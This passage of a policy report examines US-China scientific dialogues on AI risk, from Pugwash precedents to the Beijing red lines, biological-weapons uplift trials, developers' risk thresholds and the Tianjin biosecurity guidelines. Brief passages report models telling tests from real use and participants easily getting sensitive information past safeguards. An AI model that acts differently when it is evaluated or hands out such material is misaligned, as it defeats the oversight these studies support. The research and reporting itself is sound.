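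Perry Robinson's best evidence of influence is a chance meeting in May 1967, when the study group and another Pugwash group both gathered at Mariánské Lázně in Czechoslovakia. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, introduced Kissinger, who was there for the other group, to the arguments for controlling biological weapons. Two years later Kissinger was the main influence on President Nixon's decision to renounce them, which opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention.

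Perry Robinson asks whether the treaty would have come about without contacts like this one, though he accepts that it was not Kissinger's only exposure to the subject. Kissinger and Meselson were also colleagues at Harvard and could have had the same conversation there, which is another reason to doubt that the treaty depended on this contact.

The study group's technical work on biological weapons had less effect on the treaty. By early 1971 the negotiating governments were deciding to leave out serious verification, which the trial inspections had been meant to support. SIPRI also publicly opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because it thought one would amount to condoning chemical warfare.

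Pugwash is therefore a fair precedent for scientists who want to influence governments, but a weaker one for publishing red lines. On biological weapons, whatever influence Pugwash had came mostly through private contact and technical study, which began in earnest after its leaders had seen the limits of public statements. The nearest modern equivalent to the study group may be the working group of AI evaluators that NTI and Concordia AI set up in August 2026, which compares test results and does not issue a manifesto.

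### Signatures that bind nobody

None of the joint statements is legally binding, and critics also object to the wording and the choice of signatories. Futurism described the Venice statement as strong on what the world should do about AI risks but "relatively vague" about what those risks are and how they might arise. The Beijing statement is more specific, but it still depends on words such as "substantially" and "unduly". The organisers choose whom to invite, and people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to come, so a statement can appear to represent scientists in general when its signatories already agreed on most points.

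The signatories also cannot commit anyone else, including their employers. An Anthropic employee signed in Venice, but the company makes its own decisions about China. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Semafor, Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, its most advanced model at the time.

Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing red lines, told a panel in April 2026 that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes him in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

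#### American fears that dialogue serves Beijing

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. He was speaking about government talks, but the concern applies at least as much to talks between scientists, because they know more secrets worth stealing than most diplomats do. Senators did not divide along party lines. Andy Kim, another Democrat and a former diplomat, was open to talks if he could see the details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

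The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before the May 2026 summit. The paper welcomes talks but warns against signing anything, citing two earlier treaties. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and by the time Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had spent years designing their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly violated it on a huge scale. R Street argues that both risks would be high with an AI treaty, because outsiders cannot tell a research programme that obeys it from one that breaks it, and AI has nothing like a ship's tonnage to measure.

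This example counts against the Pugwash precedent, since the Soviet Union broke one of the treaties that admirers of Pugwash credit it with influencing. But it proves somewhat less than R Street wants it to. Perry Robinson records that the United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969 and 1970, before the treaty existed. The treaty therefore did not make the country give up a weapons programme it would otherwise have kept, although the American government may have trusted Soviet compliance too much.

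R Street's complaint is also nearly the opposite of the complaint that the statements bind nobody. The institute does not object to voluntary norms, and it recommends crisis hotlines and continuous dialogue. But it opposes enforceable limits on AI, so the part of the Beijing text it would like least is the proposal to make market access depend on an international audit. Making the red lines enforceable would therefore satisfy critics who think they are too weak while giving R Street more to object to.

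People have had suspicions of this kind since the dialogues began. Kraft and colleagues note that some writers have portrayed Western arms control scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Delegations from communist countries often had official backing, which led one scholar in 1971 to doubt whether Pugwash was always a non-governmental organisation. A Soviet official, Vladimir Pavlichenko, attended the first 15 conferences, and Perry Robinson says that participants generally assumed he was a KGB officer. They kept meeting, presumably because they wanted their words to reach Moscow and expected that they would.

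A more practical answer to the fear of theft is to choose subjects carefully. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends discussing safety methods with low "capabilities externalities", which do little to make anyone's AI more powerful when shared. Its examples include ways to notice when a system behaves abnormally and ways to keep several systems safe when they interact. Finding safe subjects is harder with weapons, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen itself contains dangerous information. The NTI and Concordia AI working group avoids this problem by discussing only public information.

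*China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) offers some support for valuing small agreements. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that few reasonable people would disagree with that, but that no agreement with the Chinese government is easy. If so, it has some significance that well-connected Chinese scientists signed a far more demanding text eight months earlier. The difficulty of getting the government to agree to even a simple statement also suggests that a scientist's signature is far from a government commitment.

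#### Chinese fears that safety rules would hold China back

The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) describes a conflict between safety and China's effort to catch up with the leading American laboratories. Even moderate proposals usually require developers to devote a significant share of their computing power to safety research, and China may be unwilling to accept the slower progress that could result. This is an outside prediction about Chinese behaviour, but two signatories, Zhang Hongjiang and Zhang Ya-Qin, have shown a hint of the same reluctance. Both signed the demand for a third of research budgets to go to safety, and then publicly called for less.

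In their own statements, Chinese scientific bodies object mainly to exclusion. In April 2026, four days before the London meeting opened, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a joint appeal on AI governance. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) quotes them as opposing "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'". A few weeks earlier, several Chinese scientific groups had announced they would boycott a leading AI conference because it had used an American sanctions list to bar some Chinese scholars from submitting papers.

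A reader with these grievances could easily distrust the Beijing enforcement plan. If access to markets depended on an international audit and Western governments dominated the auditing body, the rule could become another way to shut out Chinese companies. The signatories did not name an auditor, so they did not rule this out.

The societies still called security the "baseline requirement" for AI research and governance. Liang Zheng, who directs a centre for AI governance at Tsinghua, told Xinhua that scientific groups have a duty to build consensus and define boundaries, much as the IDAIS scientists say of themselves. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, has urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". The more serious Chinese objection, it seems, is to rules that others write and enforce.

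Restrictions on both sides may do more damage than any argument about safety. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warned that these restrictions could undermine the renewed official dialogue. It cited American plans for extra security reviews of Chinese models and Alibaba's ban on internal use of Anthropic's Claude, which came after a Chinese government database reported a "backdoor" in the model.

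### Narrow measures against chemical and biological misuse

In March 2024, the month of the Beijing meeting, Heslop and Keep (2024) proposed a much smaller agenda for the coming US-China government talks in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue*, an article in The Diplomat. They wanted the talks to begin with AI tools that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The article does not mention the red lines, but its proposal amounts to an alternative to them.

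Heslop and Keep thought that most of the concern in the press was about the wrong systems. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had got a chatbot to explain how to acquire and release several viruses. But the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had found that chatbots gave unskilled people little more help than the internet. Making a usable weapon also takes tacit knowledge that people acquire only through years in a laboratory.

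They were more concerned about biological design tools, specialised models for work such as designing proteins. These tools could help with toxins such as ricin and might soon help with whole viruses, although users would still need real expertise.

They saw a similar danger in chemistry. In 2022 a company showed that its AI system for designing molecules could design the nerve agent VX and unknown molecules that might serve as weapons. A year later, chemists connected a language model to laboratory tools so it could carry out instructions such as making an insect repellent.

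Heslop and Keep also made a political argument. Neither government wants these weapons to spread, so their interests already matched, even if talks on nuclear arms might be difficult. The United States had finished destroying its chemical stockpile. China had suffered chemical and biological attacks in the Second World War and had since accepted hundreds of inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Heslop and Keep also thought cooperation could give the two countries a fresh start after their quarrels over Covid-19.

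Their practical measures focused on the point where a digital design becomes a physical object. A biological agent that exists only on a computer cannot infect anyone, so many of the non-proliferation experts they interviewed wanted regulators to concentrate on this "digital-physical frontier", including desktop machines that make DNA and RNA. This approach is attractive because a government can regulate a machine or a delivery without deciding how dangerous a particular AI model is.

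Shortly before the Geneva talks, CNAS (2024) advised both governments to keep their discussions as focused as possible and avoid grandstanding. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith, who works on AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that dangerous open models belong to no single state and threaten all of them. Goldsmith wants shared standards for screening the private production of harmful biological agents, and thinks the United States should not rule out exchanging intelligence with China about such models.

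Pugwash provides a precedent here too, perhaps a better one than the test ban. In the 1980s its scientists worked with SIPRI on a single chemical, thiodiglycol, a textile solvent that Iraq had been buying to make mustard gas. They traced how much of it the world normally produced and consumed, so that negotiators could judge competing schemes for detecting diversions. Perry Robinson credits the study with "concrete influence" on that debate and on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. He makes this claim with more confidence than he shows about the Biological Weapons Convention.

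#### What a narrow agenda leaves out

The technical picture has changed since early 2024, and earlier reassurances about chatbots are now much less convincing. By 2026 the London signatories could cite studies that had found AI substantially helped people write virology protocols. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, point out that several leading AI companies have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This does not prove that the models provide such help, but an agenda built mainly around specialist tools would now look too narrow. The case for checks at the physical step remains as strong as it was.

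A narrow agenda also leaves out four of the five Beijing red lines, those on self-replication, power seeking, cyberattacks and deception. Defenders of the broad approach can reply that AI scientists most need to agree on these dangers, because existing treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons. It is also unclear whether Beijing would prefer the narrow agenda. *AI Safety in China* took Xie Feng's remark about brakes as a sign that there was room for a wider discussion than Washington had proposed. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control".

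Chemical and biological weapons are also a difficult subject for governments. Goldsmith's proposal to exchange intelligence would bring back some of the suspicion that focusing only on terrorists avoids. Heslop and Keep hoped cooperation would help heal the Covid-19 dispute, but the dispute could just as well make either side refuse to discuss its laboratories.

As a middle course between a list of prohibitions and a set of technical checks, Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum in which AI developers and weapons experts decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Companies often see a new capability first, but judging whether it creates a real danger takes knowledge of weapons. More than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California in April 2026 to start such a process. If Chinese developers take part, the process could provide the regular technical judgement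 that a red line like the Beijing one lacks.

### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress. Much of it depends on facts.

One open question is whether anyone can test models against the Beijing red line on weapons. R Street's case depends on the claim that nobody can tell compliance from cheating in AI. If testers could reliably measure how much a model helps someone design a weapon, that claim would be wrong for this red line, although a government could still hide a model from the testers. If they cannot, the red line remains a statement of intent, and checks on DNA orders become more attractive.

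Government action is another way to test the three views. People who see the statements as groundwork need to find an official rule, treaty proposal or negotiating position that drew on the statements. A minister's general remark about AI safety would not be enough, since ministers made such remarks before the scientists met. Advocates of narrow measures would expect governments to have done more on screening than on red lines. Critics who call the texts empty would expect governments to have done little on either.

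Even if governments did act, the statements may not have been the reason. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the 2026 talks would seek ways to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, an aim that closely resembles the main concern of the London scientists and of the Brookings report. But in April Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and both governments could have reached the same conclusion from that news alone.

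Perry Robinson's story about Kissinger is an example of better evidence, because it has a named official, a dated conversation and a later decision on the same subject. He published the story three decades after the conversation, and he was still not certain that it had led to the decision.

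## Whether the weapons red line can be tested

The scientists who met in Beijing wanted researchers to turn each red line into a test before any model came close to crossing it. To test the weapons line, researchers first have to settle what it means. The IDAIS signatories ruled out AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design any weapon of mass destruction, "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". Almost every phrase is open to interpretation, so the same model could pass or fail depending on how a tester reads the sentence.

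### The wording of the sentence

"Substantially" can describe a ratio or a difference, and the two can give opposite answers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat a biological attack as a chain of six stages, all of which must succeed. The attacker's overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, assuming success at the stages before:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

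In an invented case with only two stages, a person has a 20 per cent chance of producing a workable plan and a 1 per cent chance of then carrying it out, or 0.2 per cent overall. If an AI system raises the first figure to 80 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance becomes 0.8 per cent. The person is now four times as likely to succeed but will still fail more than 99 times in 100. Anterola and colleagues would then multiply this chance by the number of attempts in a year and the harm from each success, so a fourfold gain matters far more if many people try. The Beijing signatories mentioned only ability, not the number of attempts or the harm.

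The red line refers to the ability "of actors", so a test has to involve people, or at least an estimate of what people could do with the model. A high exam score by the model alone is not enough. "Actors" also covers everyone from a lone beginner to a state laboratory, and their starting abilities differ widely.

Because the Beijing wording uses "design", a model could cross the line by helping with work on paper, even if nobody could then make the weapon. Anthropic's thresholds, by contrast, concern help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. But "design" can also mean inventing something new. In that narrow sense, the line would miss a beginner who copies a known agent, such as a virus, which is the case developers had in mind when they wrote their lower thresholds.

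The end of the sentence is even harder to test because "violate" is ambiguous. It could mean that no AI system should violate the conventions, or that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to violate them. The comma before "or" favours the first reading, and Silicon UK adopted it by dropping the "or" and printing the phrases as a list of things no system should do. But the conventions bind states, not software, so it is unclear how an AI system could violate them.

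The second reading makes more sense, and it widens the red line. The Biological Weapons Convention bans producing and acquiring weapons as well as developing them, so substantial help with making a known agent would count, whereas for nuclear weapons only help with design would. Testing would still be difficult because whether the conventions ban an activity depends on its purpose, and no experiment can measure a future user's purpose. Researchers therefore have to build a harmful purpose into the test, either by asking participants to play attackers or by choosing tasks an attacker would need to do.

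### Baselines, people and safeguards

Most studies compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. OpenAI's framework uses an older baseline, the tools available in 2021, so help from all chatbots released since then counts towards its threshold.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that used a rival AI model as the baseline, testing whether Beam helped novices plan better than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, did. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to decide whether releasing it would make matters worse, but a poor way to police a red line, because developers might never cross a line defined this way. If each of five successive models raised success rates by a fifth over the one before, the last would give about two and a half times the original rate, yet no single release would look alarming.

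The choice of participants matters just as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) set a minimum and a maximum level of training. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. Readers can therefore infer little from the results about complete beginners and nothing about experts, who might gain more from a model that can help design something new.

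The tester must also decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. The Beijing wording gives some support for doing so, because the signatories wrote that no system should increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, which concerns a system's effect. For cyberattacks, they wrote that no system should be "able to" carry them out, which concerns its capability. A chatbot that always refused would not increase anyone's ability, whatever knowledge its parameters contained. This argument fails for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

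One form of an AI model could cross the red line while another form of the same model did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of June describes one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 is provided without some of them to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5 hands most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, as The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports.

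Researchers cannot test the weapons red line directly. Steph Guerra of RAND told the newspaper that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Researchers instead use substitutes such as written plans, exam questions or laboratory tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes gains in knowledge from "real uplift" in laboratory work, and notes that few public studies have tried to measure real uplift. Anterola and colleagues found that most existing tests concentrate on the stages where information is the obstacle. There are no agreed AI tests for two later stages, where the possible consequences are greatest.

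### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the largest public attempt to measure uplift in the laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work without teachers on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

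The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The estimate suggests that AI made success slightly less likely, but the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

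If a regulator defined "substantial" as at least a doubling, the models would easily pass a rule that used only the observed rates. But a doubling lies inside the interval, so the trial cannot exclude it. If the regulator chose a tripling instead, the same nine successes would count as evidence that the models had not crossed the line. Just two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the other group.

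Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is close to a doubling of the completion rate when so few people succeed. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

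The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that the success rate with AI on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 per cent. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. If the threshold is a doubling, both best estimates fall below it and both intervals extend above it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is better treated as suggestive than as a second test.

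Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI users' trust in the models fell over the weeks.

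Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work, which is a fair description of what they observed. Whether this clears the models depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, and this trial could not do that because it would probably have missed a doubling in completion. If a regulator instead had to prove that a model had crossed the line, this trial would not be enough either.

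The trial also has limited relevance to the Beijing sentence. The participants carried out procedures and designed no weapon, so the results matter mainly if the clause about the conventions extends the red line to production. They had one advantage over an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. The models tested are now more than a year old.

### Uplift on written and computer tasks

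In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. Novices answered difficult biology questions and worked on computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had results from experts without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three.

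Zhang and colleagues write that AI models "substantially uplift novices", while Hong and colleagues found no substantial uplift. The two teams used overlapping generations of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so their different tasks probably explain most of the gap. Each team is right about its own task. The screen-based result is more relevant to a tester who takes "design" to mean work on paper, and the laboratory trial to one who cares about finished weapons.

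The study by Zhang and colleagues has weaknesses too. Only ten people did the written questions, and each worked on many. Another 47 did the longer computing tasks, usually one each. All participants knew whether they had AI. The tests mostly reward correct answers to set questions, which doesn't show that someone could design a weapon. Two findings suggest that the danger could grow even if models don't improve. The models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so people may get more out of the same systems with practice. And 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

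Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, tested something closer to what the red line covers. They had non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used only the internet, and some used a model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model and improved it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

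The team was looking for "material" uplift, a term that developers use without saying how large the gain must be, as reviewers complain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Gupta and colleagues required a gain over public tools that was both statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude, and they confirmed one only for radiological weapons. In other domains, experts sometimes rated the instructions as good as those of a teacher with a doctorate, but the people using them did not plan measurably better than people with a search engine. High-quality answers evidently do not guarantee uplift, so a tester who measures only the quality of answers could report that the red line had been crossed when it had not.

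That result crosses the Beijing line if "material" means the same as "substantial" and if the signatories counted radiological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, as the usual definition does. The team obtained it in a controlled test before release and used it to decide on safeguards. The exercise provides almost no evidence about nuclear weapons, because its scenario covered acquiring and moving materials but had no production step.

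RAND's earlier finding that chatbots added little to the information already on the internet was based on models from the summer of 2023, so it is a poor guide to current models.

### What developers reported about their own models

Anterola and colleagues collected the three largest developers' thresholds. The lower ones are similar in spirit.

| Developer | Lower biological threshold | Baseline in the wording | Reported result |
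|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, for weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None | Provisionally crossed by Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution; the same for later models including Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 handled as if they had reached it |
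| Google DeepMind | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | None | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |

These findings are mostly precautionary decisions. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its threshold. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same uncertainty at several companies that added safeguards in 2025. Bengio co-founded IDAIS, and its three other founders were senior advisers on the report. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

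Developers' upper thresholds concern help to experts or the creation of new agents, and Anthropic has come closest to reporting that a model has crossed one. The company treats Mythos 5 as able to help significantly with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model did not reach the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that models of this class pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", where "substantial" describes the risk rather than the size of the uplift.

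The upper threshold had just changed. In April 2026 it covered significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with experts, with weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of Anthropic's policies, states that a later version requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the earlier threshold, given what Anthropic wrote about the model in June.

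Anthropic had a reason to rewrite the threshold. In its April report on Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, it said that "at face value" the old wording would apply to "many models already", and that this reading did not match the risks it cared about. That may be true, but the change also shows the weakness of a threshold that a developer writes, tests and revises by itself.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 as about Mythos 5. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the company depends on evaluations that need a great deal of human labour. The newest automated test for the upper threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May, before the release of either model.

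### Whether any model has crossed it

On a broad reading, the line covers help with design given to anyone by a model without its safeguards, and some model has probably crossed it. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors is close to an admission, and the company has a commercial interest in not making one. The radiological result from Gupta and colleagues suggests the same for non-experts. Neither is conclusive. Anthropic's summary doesn't measure the help, and "significantly" may mean less to its testers than "substantially" meant to the scientists in Beijing.

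Under a narrower reading, the test is whether a beginner using a publicly released product gets much closer to a working weapon than they could with the internet alone. No public study has shown that this happens. Hong and colleagues came closest to testing it, but they used older models with safeguards partly off, and they neither found a large effect nor ruled one out. David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who spoke at the 2019 Washington meeting, told The Irish Times that scientists had not yet agreed on the level of risk.

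Several developers have said they cannot rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. Under the signatories' rule about the burden of proof, those models fail even on the narrow reading unless their safeguards are good enough to compensate. Regulators would therefore have to test the safeguards as carefully as the models.

The line can therefore be tested once somebody fixes a baseline, a group of people, a task and an effect size. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence. They did set a provisional limit for cyberattacks, where researchers can run a whole attack on a practice network. In biology, even a less ambitious trial is slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the companies were already selling newer models.

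## What governments did with the biosecurity proposals

### Three grades of evidence

Governments change their biosecurity rules for many reasons, so a new rule that resembles a joint statement may not have been influenced by it. The best evidence of influence is that a government sent the statement to an official body, referred to it, or announced that it was carrying it out. The evidence is weaker when someone from a dialogue later helps write a policy that contains wording from the joint text. It is weakest when a government adopts a similar measure and nobody can show how the statement reached the people who drafted it.

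Dates rule out some claims of influence, because a government cannot have taken a measure from a text written later. A well-documented link can also be trivial. An ambassador who forwards a document leaves a complete record of doing so, even if no laboratory, company or ministry does anything differently afterwards.

### The Tianjin Guidelines reach the United Nations

The Tianjin Guidelines have by far the longest record of citation of the biosecurity texts. On 2 September 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented them in Geneva to a meeting of experts from Biological Weapons Convention member states. *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* (Bugos, 2021) reports that the two countries wanted "all stakeholders" to endorse them at the treaty's next review conference, which is held about every five years. According to SIPRI, many states at the experts' meeting voiced support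 for the guidelines and for endorsing them at the conference.

Three weeks later Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations in New York, sent the full text to the Secretary-General. In the *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, he wrote that he was acting "upon instructions from my Government". He asked the UN to circulate the guidelines as a General Assembly document under three agenda items, on science for development, disarmament and the convention itself. He did not ask the Assembly to debate or endorse them, so the letter cited the guidelines but had almost no practical effect.

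China's endorsement of the guidelines is also somewhat circular as evidence that scientists influenced a government. The guidelines grew out of a model code that China and Pakistan had submitted to the treaty's members in 2016, and the Chinese foreign ministry supported the drafting. When China sent the finished text to the UN in New York, it was promoting a version of its own idea, with the added authority of Johns Hopkins and the world's science academies. Endorsement by a government that had not been involved from the start would be stronger evidence.

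The US State Department welcomed the text but did not comment on China's presentation in Geneva. In a statement of 17 September, which Bugos quotes, it called the InterAcademy Partnership's endorsement "an excellent first step" and hoped that scientific institutions around the world would build the principles into their own codes. In April the department had reported concerns that toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions might breach the convention, so it may have found it easier to praise the academies than Beijing.

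Credit for the text, which Chinese and American scientists had produced jointly, also began to shift. Zhang named Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins as the developers and mentioned the InterAcademy Partnership only as an endorser. Wang's *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*, in the South China Morning Post, described a multilateral effort "led by China and Pakistan". By the end of 2022 the Chinese foreign ministry was describing the guidelines as a Chinese proposal.

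### The review conference of 2022

In a working paper of April 2022, China and Pakistan, with Brazil as co-sponsor, asked the conference to endorse the guidelines and encourage everyone concerned to adopt elements of them voluntarily. They also asked the treaty's members to share their experience of spreading the guidelines between conferences and report to the next one. The second request was more useful, since it would have obliged diplomats to say what had happened.

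The sponsors, now joined by North Macedonia, submitted a new version to the conference itself, which met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. North Macedonia's diplomat Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, who had suggested the name "Tianjin" in 2018, also led the conference's informal talks on science and technology. This comes close to evidence by authorship, because someone involved in the guidelines early on was helping to negotiate the section where they would naturally have appeared.

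The Chinese foreign ministry also sponsored an event on the guidelines alongside the conference. Tianjin University reports that Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, the Philippines and Cuba spoke in support.

The Ninth BWC Review Conference did not endorse the guidelines. Its *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) mentions them only once, in an annex, as the title of working paper 61. The members also could not agree on the political declaration that such conferences normally issue, so they dropped it.

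CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) lists endorsement of the guidelines among several proposals that had broad support but "ended up being removed in an attempt to reach consensus". The others included a database for countries seeking help after a biological attack, and any reference to gender. Richard Guthrie, who wrote this account, has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006. He does not name the country or countries that objected.

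Iran is an obvious candidate for having blocked the guidelines, but the evidence is indirect. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *A new draft final document but echoes of the last Review Conference* (2022), the Iranian delegation rejected most of the forward-looking part of the draft two days before the conference ended and, when asked why, cited sanctions. The report does not mention the guidelines. They may have been dropped in a bargain over other issues.

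The United States was probably not the obstacle to endorsement. Guthrie (2025) describes it as "an advocate for the endorsement" at the 2022 conference, which was stronger support than the State Department's careful statement had offered the year before. This was a good result for the American scientists who had helped write the text. It is also the best evidence that the exchange between the two universities led the two governments to a common position, even if only on a voluntary code.

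Three days after the conference closed, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported the foreign ministry's statement that the guidelines had received "wide support". This was true, but a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the conference had adopted them.

### From "endorse" to "acknowledge"

The conference did create a working group, open to all member states, to recommend ways to strengthen the convention. Like the conference, the group decides by consensus, so any one member can block a sentence in its recommendations. It began meeting in 2023, which gave governments another chance to take up the guidelines.

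By October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) had a paragraph devoted to the guidelines, in which members would "welcome" them "as one of the useful models for voluntary use by stakeholders". The draft was submitted by the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, which had co-sponsored the guidelines in 2022. This may have helped, but the draft drew on the work of several diplomats, any of whom could have contributed the paragraph.

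At the December 2025 session the United States changed its position, saying it could not agree to a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines without mentioning any other codes. Guthrie cites this as a reminder that political change at home affects what delegations say in Geneva. The objection was fairly mild, and naming a second code might have resolved it.

The December session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the group added another session in February 2026. By the time it met again in August, the verb in the draft had weakened to "acknowledge". The United States now proposed deleting the sentence altogether. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records the responses:

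- Iran wanted members only to "take note" of the guidelines.
- Russia indicated that it did not share the American position.
- China pointed out that earlier text had used "endorse", and said "acknowledge" was as far as it could go.

Guthrie's reports on the rest of that week don't record a settlement or give a reason for the harder American line. Washington may no longer have wanted to help pass a text so closely identified with Beijing, regardless of who had co-written it. The principles had not changed since 2021, and China was now defending a considerably weaker commitment than the one it first proposed.

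The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The treaty's secretariat calculated in August that negotiators had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. But all of this agreement is provisional, and no state is bound by any part of it if the report as a whole fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

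If members adopt the sentence, they would cite the guidelines in a recommendation to the review conference due in 2027. It would be the first time the treaty's members had cited them collectively, five years after China first asked for this. Even if the United States gets its way, the October 2025 draft could still retain another paragraph, which encourages states to develop voluntary codes of conduct and teaching in bioethics without naming a code. But treaty members had already recognised the importance of such codes in 2006, so that paragraph would not be evidence of influence from Tianjin or Baltimore.

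#### Scientific advice and AI

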